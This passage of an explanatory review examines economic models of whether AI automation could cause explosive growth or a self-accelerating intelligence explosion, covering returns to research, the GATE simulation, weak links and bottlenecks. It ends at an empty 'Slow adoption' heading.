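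Land and other natural resources weaken the feedback, because investment cannot create more of them. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to these resources at less than 5 percent. If the share stays at 5 percent and machines do all the work, long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital earns a third of income. Technology that improved by 1 percent a year would support growth of 20 percent, and explosive growth would require technology to improve by 1.5 percent a year. In this version, growth is fast but steady unless technological progress speeds up. Hanson reached a similar result in 2001 with a model in which the productivity of computers doubled every two years. Growth in the model rose from 4.3 to 45 percent a year as computers took over all human work.

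Even with the right machines, building enough of them would take time. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The computing power of these chips had been doubling about every ten months, and at that rate it would take about seven years to match the world's roughly 3.6 billion human workers. Davidson allowed two decades between the arrival of AI that could do any remote job and explosive growth, although he expected the gap to be a matter of years.

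In the main text of his study, Davidson gave explosive growth this century a probability of more than 10 percent. He combined a chance of over 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time with a chance of over one third that explosive growth would follow. In an appendix he estimated about 30 percent, but said that on another day he might have gone as low as 15 or as high as 60. He thought it more likely, at about 40 percent, that income per person would grow by less than 1.5 percent a year. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they depend on his 2021 view that AI able to do any remote job had about a 45 percent chance of arriving by 2080.

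### A jump in output from partial automation

Growth could also be explosive for a time if machines took over most tasks quickly but people still had to do the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu treat the economy as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary, and suppose that machines supply unlimited labour for the automated ones. If f is the share of tasks that still need people and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of:

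(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

With a tenth of tasks left for workers and an elasticity of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Moving all the workers to those tasks gives them ten times as much labour, which explains part of the rise. The rest comes from the abundance of everything else, which makes each hour of that labour ten times as productive.

A hundredfold increase would mean growth of 58 percent a year if it took a decade, but less than 10 percent a year if it took 50 years. Even in the faster case, growth would eventually fall back, because the increase happens only once.

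Erdil and Besiroglu regard this as the weakest part of their case. Nobody knows what share of tasks would remain, and machines would not supply unlimited labour at first. If AI added only nine times the existing labour on each task, output could rise at most tenfold even with full automation. Their elasticity comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy, which found values between 0.45 and 0.87, but tasks may be harder to substitute for one another than capital is for labour. Overall, after considering objections such as regulation and scarce resources, they think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

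### The GATE model

These calculations assume that AI can already do the work. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a simulation that also covers how investment produces such AI. The simulated world economy begins with output of $110 trillion a year, 3.6 billion workers and $450 trillion of capital. Each year, it divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research into better chips and software.

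Chips and research determine the supply of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for software improvements. If new software needs half as many operations for the same result, effective compute doubles. The simulated economy uses some of this compute to train new AI systems and the rest to run them.

Training determines which tasks AI can do. Above a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. For example, if full automation takes 10,000 times as much compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. Running the trained systems then provides "digital workers", and a thousand times the computation needed to match one person at a task provides a thousand of them. People move to the tasks that AI cannot yet do, and higher output pays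 for more chips and research.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50–70 percent of tasks. They had not expected such large effects so long before full automation.

GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. Under the formula for partial automation, unlimited digital workers on 30 percent of tasks would then multiply the total supply of labour by 2.5 and output by 1.8, even with no increase in other capital. Growth would average 22 percent a year if this happened over three years, but 3 percent if it took twenty. The growth rate therefore depends as much on how fast automation happens as on the share of tasks automated.

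Automation is fast in GATE because investment is enormous. The model assumes a single planner who knows in advance how AI will progress and chooses investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner gains a great deal by automating their jobs sooner. In the default simulation, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. The Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments at the time, was $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho think the world may be investing too little, but they accept that investors may see problems the model misses. Either way, a simulation with such high spending is a poor guide to growth at actual levels of investment.

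Several other assumptions make growth faster. Two are that computing power alone is enough to automate physical work, with no separate cost for robots, and that people move between tasks without delay. The elasticity between tasks again comes from estimates for the whole economy, and with a lower value the remaining human tasks would constrain growth more. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that AI would have to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerated.

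GATE also leaves out some possible sources of growth. In the model, technology outside AI never improves, so automated research cannot make the rest of the economy more productive. Growth comes from accumulating capital and digital workers, and GATE increasingly resembles the AK model as automation proceeds.

Potlogea and Ho tested three changes that slow growth. One reduces research investment because companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. Another makes investors unsure whether AI will ever automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and the last prevents displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three in place, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. These results support the claim that the acceleration does not depend on any one of the three assumptions they changed. The tests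 leave out robots and the time businesses need to adopt new technology.

Potlogea and Ho do not treat the simulations as forecasts. The default simulation has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. They recommend optimism about AI's effect on growth, but with only moderate confidence, and they reject near-certainty either way about whether growth will exceed 30 percent a year this century.

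## Could automated research speed itself up?

Machines that did all the work would also do the research, including research on AI itself. An intelligence explosion would follow only if the supply of AI researchers grew fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The idea production equation

Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If A is the level of technology and R is research effort, then:

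growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

The constant δ represents researchers' productivity. The exponent λ is at most one and measures how much additional researchers contribute when they work at the same time. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress only about 50 percent faster, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When it is above zero, the same research effort produces slower growth as technology advances.

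In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond. People catch the easiest fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which examined Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The doublings continued between 1971 and 2014, but each one required 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in 1971. For the US economy as a whole, the paper found that research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a steady rate.

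In the equation, growth is steady when technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, a ratio called the returns to research. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, which implies returns of about five. Chip research therefore had very high returns even though research productivity fell steeply. Thorstad cites the fall as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but the equation already allows for it through β, and the prospect of an explosion depends on how large β is compared with λ.

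### When technology supplies the researchers

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models put AI into this equation. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficiently the software uses them. Doubling A then allows twice as many AI researchers to run at once, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

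If λ is larger than β, meaning that returns to research are above one, the growth rate rises as technology improves. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns to research | β | First five doubling times, in months | Time to improve a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4, 5.2 | 4.7 years |
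| 1.2 | 0.5 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7, 9.1 | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 0.6 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 12, 13.3, 14.8, 16.4, 18.2 | 17 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 12, 18.2, 27.6, 41.8, 63.3 | 122 years |

The model reaches a singularity after 5.3 years with returns of 2, and after 15 years with returns of 1.2. In the slower case, progress is hard to distinguish from steady growth for the first few doublings.

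The starting speed can matter as much as the returns. If automation shortened the first doubling to one month, every figure in the table would be twelve times smaller. Software with returns of 0.8 would then improve a thousandfold in 17 months, even though its progress would keep slowing.

### How large are the returns?

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Forethought, 2025) reports estimates of the returns for several kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for general problem solvers. These figures measure only efficiency, meaning the same result for less computation. Better software can also do new things, which raises the returns, while a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers them. Allowing for both, Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2, with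 a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It gives software alone about an even chance of sustaining accelerating progress.

AI could also improve the chips it runs on. Forethought starts from returns of about five for chip technology, close to the Moore's law figure above. It lowers this to three because human thinking is only part of what goes into chip research, then doubles it because better chips also allow more capable AI. It then reduces the result to about four because the easiest improvements are made first. Chips may also be approaching physical limits, so Forethought puts the chance that this loop would accelerate by itself at 65 percent. It gives 80 percent for a third loop, in which robots build chip factories and more robots.

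These odds are rough judgments that leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They also cover only whether progress would accelerate, not how fast it would be. A loop that depends on new factories could accelerate for years and still be slower than one that depends only on software.

### Feedback between fields

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model what they call an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The model has a technological feedback loop between research sectors and an economic one. In the technological loop, for example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, which is the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, higher output funds more research. In the model,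 growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

A simple case with two sectors, software and chip technology, shows how the loops combine. The number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Suppose AI does all the research in both sectors and each has returns of 0.6. When the number of AI researchers grows by 10 percent, each sector can sustain growth of 6 percent, and together they increase the number of researchers by about 12 percent. Progress therefore accelerates, although it would slow down with either sector alone. This happens whenever the returns of the two sectors add up to more than one.

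Partial automation can also contribute. If AI did 5 percent of chip research, and tasks were moderately easy to substitute for one another (an elasticity of one), chip technology would add 5 percent of its returns to the sum. If chip returns were four, this would add 0.2. Software returns of 0.9 would then bring the sum to 1.1, above the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation that produces a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5 percent automated. They calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress but assumed the levels of automation, so the result does not show when the six years might begin. Full automation of software research is also a much more demanding assumption than 5 percent automation elsewhere, since AI would have to take over every part of the research. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks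 do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to measure how fast AI research on a fixed stock of chips would have to progress to speed itself up. He objects that the usual equation treats researchers as interchangeable quantities of effort. The equation therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

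Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. AI can improve in efficiency, which is how much research it does per unit of computation on the tasks it can perform, or in capability, which is the share of tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computation is spread over more tasks, and total AI labour does not grow. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research, and progress accelerates indefinitely only if both returns are above one.

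Tadepalli estimates that the amount AI can do per unit of computation grows about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading AI companies has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli measures capability using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46 percent of the trend to better software and the rest to more computing power, and arrives at returns of 3.45.

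Tadepalli's estimate partly answers another of Thorstad's objections. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of a process speeds up and the remaining tenth does not, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. That limit applies only while the remaining tenth stays the same size, and in Tadepalli's estimate that tenth shrinks quickly enough. But the estimate extrapolates from 96 tasks and assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length.

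Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated combinations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. He has firmer evidence that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the combinations.

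Efficiency is also where the evidence conflicts most. One of his sources, based on the prices of open models, implies a 3.2-fold improvement a year. In another, researchers retrained older types of model with and without individual innovations. Their experiments accounted for an efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of that came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of computation. Only a 2.6-fold gain, about 9 percent a year, was independent of scale. If that finding holds for current systems, software progressed as fast as it did largely because computing power was growing, and an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is considerably less likely.

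### Experiments and parallel work

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A thousand times as many researchers on the same chips could run only about the same number of large experiments. Tadepalli leaves this limit out of his model, but he cites Whitfill and Wu (2025), whose estimates of how easily researchers can make up for a lack of computing power range from not at all to quite easily. At the low end, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Eth and Davidson, whom Forethought cites, put the returns for software at between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for the shortage, which leaves open whether automated research could speed itself up.

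Historical estimates may also overstate how much researchers contributed to progress. Companies acquired far more computing power while they were hiring, so some of the progress came from running more and larger experiments. However, a huge number of AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each result.

Even with unlimited chips, researchers cannot do everything at once. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory build robots faster. The factory would not double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers joined the project, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. The standard equation allows for duplicated work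 through λ, but it still implies that a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast.

Trammell proposes that useful research effort equals the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current methods can divide up and coordinate. He calls those methods parallelization technology. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only keeps pace with technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

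Two features of AI research make the limit plausible. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so adding chips can shorten the run only so far. A million AI researchers would also need to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model may be poor at this because they share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

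AI researchers would have advantages too. They can share code and records instantly, and a new copy needs no training or introduction to the project. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in the number that can work together, and thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. He also notes that AI could speed up research by becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous. Nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving teams of different sizes the same research problem and amount of time to see when adding AI researchers stops helping.

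### Retraining time

AI improves itself in rounds, because a company has to design, train and test each new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the most favourable case in 1985. If AI took over the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed of the AI researchers. Each doubling would then take half as long as the last. If the first took two years, the singularity would come after four years in total.

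Solomonoff's example reaches a singularity because the rounds become arbitrarily short. If every round took at least three months, at most 16 could take place in four years. Each would add a finite improvement, so the total would be finite, however large the improvements were. The continuous equation behind the table above leaves out this limit because it treats every small gain as speeding up research immediately.

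Progress could still be very fast with a minimum generation time. If a new generation arrived every three months and was twice as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise 16-fold a year. Growth could keep accelerating if each generation brought a larger improvement than the one before. Ord considers it more plausible that progress would speed up as generations became shorter, settle at a high but steady rate once they could shorten no further, and finally level off.

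How short the rounds could become depends on what AI is improving. Ord estimates that a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades, and a better method for the main stage of training months. The software tools around an AI system can change within seconds, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

### Can more efficient AI do everything?

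The models above mostly describe a growing supply of AI labour. Ord argues that this is a "labour explosion", since A measures efficiency, not intelligence. He regards it as roughly a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But more efficient AI would not necessarily be good at every task.

A lack of training data could limit how much of research AI can automate. People rarely write down the practical knowledge they use, and some skills depend on the details of a particular setting. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose solutions a computer can check automatically. Mathematics and programming offer many such problems, but choosing a promising research direction offers few. AI systems might therefore become far more efficient and still depend on people for the parts of research where success is hard to score. Better methods of learning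 from limited data would ease this problem, and finding them is itself a goal of AI research.

Progress in intelligence is also hard to describe with a growth rate. Thorstad observes that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess ratings and in predicting the weather or the shapes of proteins. If intelligence behaves the same way, computing power would have to grow far faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

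Ord responds to this kind of argument by noting that chess ratings are logarithmic. A steady rise in a player's rating means that the player's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, so the same progress is linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by odds. This response weakens the evidence from chess, but it also makes it harder to claim that intelligence itself will grow at any particular rate. Forecasts based on the amount of research AI can do avoid much of this difficulty.

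### How long could the acceleration last?

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI will improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary, so he asks for strong evidence that rapid growth would last long enough to produce such a gap.

Thorstad applies this test to the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers pointed to Alan Turing, who helped create the computer although his abilities exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that talent for designing machines is not the same as general intelligence, and that Turing may have had far more of that talent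 than an average person.

The same criticism applies, less severely, to the newer estimates of returns. They cover many years and several kinds of software, but they describe research done by people at past levels of technology. Forethought accepts that returns must eventually fall below one as systems approach physical limits. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that those limits are probably distant. By one very rough comparison, language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood, so their efficiency could double about 17 more times before it matched the brain's. This suggests that much better methods exist, but it doesn't show how hard they are to find.

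Thorstad's conclusion does not rule out explosive economic growth. He separates the claim he rejects from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. AI systems no more intelligent than good human scientists could still give an economy a vast research workforce.

### A century of progress in a decade

Research could speed up greatly even if software returns were below one, as long as companies continued to add computing power and improve their models. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, on the trends of early 2025, the supply of AI research could grow about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 percent for human research effort. They multiply the yearly growth in computing power available for running AI, about 2.5-fold, by the yearly growth in the efficiency of running it, about tenfold. The efficiency estimate is based partly on prices,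 which fell 500-fold in under three years for a given level of performance.

Growth in AI research effort has little effect on total research effort at first, because AI contributes only a small share. Once AI does as much research as people, the total begins to grow nearly as fast as AI research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a version of the idea production equation to estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into the following decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade, or nearly double every year.

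The required increase depends on how much researchers get in each other's way. If human research effort grows by 4 percent a year and λ is one, the equation above gives an increase of about 850-fold. If λ is 0.5, it gives about 25,000-fold, or 2.8-fold a year. Both increases are far slower than 25-fold a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a conservative case in which training runs stop getting larger and no software feedback loop develops. Each year, efficiency improves 2.5-fold and computing power for running AI doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold. Over ten years that is a ten-million-fold increase, enough in their model for more than three hundred years of progress at current rates.

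The tenfold gain in efficiency may be too high for a period without larger training runs and better chips. Tadepalli uses a price-based estimate of 3.2-fold a year, which excludes hardware improvements. Combined with a 2.5-fold increase in computing power, this would still give eightfold growth in AI research effort, so the argument does not depend on the exact rate.

Whether automated research could speed itself up depends largely on how far thinking can replace other parts of research. Drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment and people. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the remaining ones extremely well. They add that fast progress in fields such as mathematics and computational biology could raise the average rate of progress even if medicine or particle physics made none. Even with these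 limits, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

Averaging across fields is reasonable for measuring scientific progress, but it is less informative about output, which may depend on the fields that advance slowly. To allow for physical experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort tenfold, to 10,000-fold. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but the more important assumption is that extra effort can compensate for these constraints at all. If some experiments take a fixed amount of time, or if research reaches the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes, no increase in the number of AI researchers would be enough.

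## What could hold growth back even if AI is very capable?

Fields that advance slowly hold back output even more than they hold back science. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, yet they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. Output also depends on work that machines do badly, on equipment that takes years to build and on what people want to buy. Some of these obstacles would only delay explosive growth, others would limit how rich the economy could become, and a few could prevent explosive growth altogether.

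### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker now produces many times more. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or people would stop becoming musicians. So concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and they take a growing share of spending if audiences keep coming. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives health care, education and government as modern examples.

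Baumol's cost disease slows growth because an economy's productivity growth is roughly the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose two sectors each take half of spending, and productivity rises by 10 percent a year in one and stays the same in the other. Overall growth starts at 5 percent. If falling prices then shrink the first sector's share of spending to a tenth, overall growth drops to 1 percent, even though that sector's productivity still rises by 10 percent a year.

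Computing seems to have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The number of transistors on a chip has grown 50 million-fold over roughly half a century. Computers became so cheap that their share of income fell, as one would expect if the elasticity of substitution is below one.

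### Why the speed of automation matters

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built Baumol's idea into a model of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Production in their model requires many tasks. Machines gradually take over more of them, and people do the rest. Each newly automated task raises the share of income that goes to machines, but cheaper machines lower it. These two effects can cancel out, so automation can continue for a very long time while growth and workers' share of income stay steady. Erdil and Besiroglu note that in some versions of the model, growth stays limited even when automation is nearly complete. Growth can still explode if machines take over every task in both production and research.

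A simple case with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks shows how weak links work. The tasks then combine like equal stretches of a journey. If a driver could cover half the route instantly, the trip would take half as long, so the average speed would double but could go no higher. Similarly, if half of all tasks became free, output would double, and moving the displaced workers to the other tasks would double it again. With b as the share of tasks that become free, the earlier formula for partial automation becomes:

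1/(1 − b)²

| Share of tasks that become free | Output multiplied by | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 4 | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| 90% | 100 | 58% | 26% | 10% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 151% | 58% | 20% |

The ceiling in the second column comes from weak links, the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Output can rise at most fourfold if machines can do only half of all tasks, however well they do them. The growth rate depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks. To keep growth at 30 percent, they would have to take over about 12 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, or about 17 percent with an elasticity of 0.3.

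Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that an infinite supply of it would raise output by only about 2 percent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. They also calculate the effect of unlimited AI labour for all the work that people can do at a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output rises by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, by half with 0.5, and more than threefold with 0.75.

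These examples hold everything else constant, including where people work. If the displaced office workers all moved to the remaining jobs, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of less than a fifth. If investment then raised the stock of other capital in proportion to output, output would reach about 2.7 times its original level but rise no further. The low figures therefore describe the economy before it adjusts, and adjustment takes time.

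### How fast machines have taken over so far

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure the pace of past automation. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several US industries and in private business as a whole, and estimate how much of each task machines did in different decades. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, a tenth of the pace needed for 30 percent growth at an elasticity of 0.3.

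Automating a task does not raise productivity much at first, because firms switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker and so save nothing at that moment. The gains come later, because machines keep improving at their tasks while people improve little. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's graduates, without a computer, are much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than graduates were in 1950. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs.

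They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but those tasks would have become a negligible part of the economy.

This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the case for automation as the main source of growth would largely disappear. Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

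### A slow explosion

Their simulations extend this history into the future, with machines gradually taking over research as well as production. More automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates, but slowly. In the draft of January 2026, output was only 4 percent higher by 2040 than with steady growth, and 19 percent higher by 2060. The March draft lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 and put the gain by 2060 at 13 percent. It is still marked "Preliminary — the numbers may change".

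In the long run, the economy can follow one of three paths:

- People always do some essential tasks, 3 percent of them in the simulation. Growth rises for a long time but eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve.
- Machines take over every task by some definite date, and growth becomes explosive.
- The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the March draft, growth on this path rises very slowly towards 19 percent a year.

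If automation continues at its historical pace, the three paths will be indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and no one could tell from growth statistics whether the economy was heading for explosion or stagnation.

The 19 percent figure is also very sensitive to the inputs. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback in a single number, which is 0.95 in the March draft. Growth explodes if that number is above 1, as it was in the January draft, and if it were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent. The simulations are better evidence that growth would accelerate slowly at past rates of automation than they are for any particular long-run outcome.

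Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones puts growth in 2040 at 13 percent and concludes that growth could explode, but slowly.

### When computing power is the weak link

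The economist Pascual Restrepo assumes in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that AI can do any human job if it has enough computing power. As computing power expands, machines take over all the work that would otherwise hold growth back, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. Output then grows in step with computing power, so growth depends on how fast the economy can add chips and the electricity to run them.

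Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that movement and perception are often harder for machines than mathematics. In Bara's numerical example, output depends equally on cognitive and physical work, and computing power grows by 22 percent a year. AI takes over all cognitive work after about 12 years. Taking over physical work takes 92 years, because Bara assumes it needs ten million times as much computation. In the decades between, output grows about half as fast as computing power, or roughly 10 percent a year.

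Both dates depend on how fast computing power grows. If it doubled every ten months, as the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips had been by early 2026, the 92 years would shrink to 22. But if some physical tasks could not be automated at any price, no amount of computing power would remove the limit.

### Can automation outrun the weak links?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' expectations largely to weak links. Potlogea and Ho think economists overrate the importance of weak links. In their GATE simulations, growth usually still accelerated greatly when they made tasks much harder to substitute for one another. They add that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal may be forcing the model to produce the answer they expected.

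GATE differs most from Jones and Tonetti's model in how fast automation happens. At the historical pace, machines would need about 21 years to take over 30 percent of the remaining human tasks. If they did it in three years, the elasticity of substitution between tasks was 0.6, as in GATE, and nothing else was scarce, output would grow by about 35 percent a year. Lowering the elasticity to 0.3 would cut growth to between 18 and 19 percent, but keeping it at 0.6 and automating the tasks over 21 years would cut growth to about 4 percent.

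Bottlenecks could speed up automation, because a machine that can do the one task holding back everything else is extremely valuable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn tasks from the data their use generates. In this model, if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms direct more capital to the tasks with the least data, and machines eventually take over every task. The innovation-network model of Davidson and colleagues likewise allows a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. But a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after robot vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA.

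The disagreement is partly about which tasks will still need people. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will continue to calm confused dementia patients at night, rewire old buildings and run kindergartens. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to their paper, predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth depends on. It argues that AI's ability to learn many different tasks is a break with the past, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show it. General-purpose robots would then allow growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, with energy as the next constraint.

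This reply addresses the right question, since the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering once people have no essential tasks left. But its answer depends on robots reaching human ability around the end of this decade. Bayesian Investor considers the remaining problems ordinary hardware engineering, but Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario implies that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later.

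People could still limit growth even if machines could do every task, because somebody may have to check the results. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of doing work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, which depends on human time and experience. AI systems could check one another, but they may miss the same errors. Automating junior jobs would also mean that fewer people gain the experience needed to check work well. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip the checks under competitive pressure. In that case, the difficulty of verification would limit how much of the output was useful more than it would limit measured growth.

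### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. However, they argue that models of explosive growth depend on five conditions, all of which would have to hold in practice:

- Machines take over work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, even though other goods and services still require human workers or scarce materials.
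- The extra output finds buyers, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- Technology advances explosively because AI does the research.

A list of requirements can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If five conditions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about a third. At 60 percent each, it would be 8 percent. But these conditions are related, since AI that could do research well would probably also be good at helping firms adopt it and at defending computer networks. Explosive technological progress is also not strictly necessary, because growth in the AK model can reach double digits with no new technology.

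Erdil and Besiroglu discuss nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce resources, slow automation, the difficulty of alignment (making AI behave as intended), and a preference for human-made goods. They complain that many critics name an obstacle without calculating how much it would slow growth.

### Slow adoption

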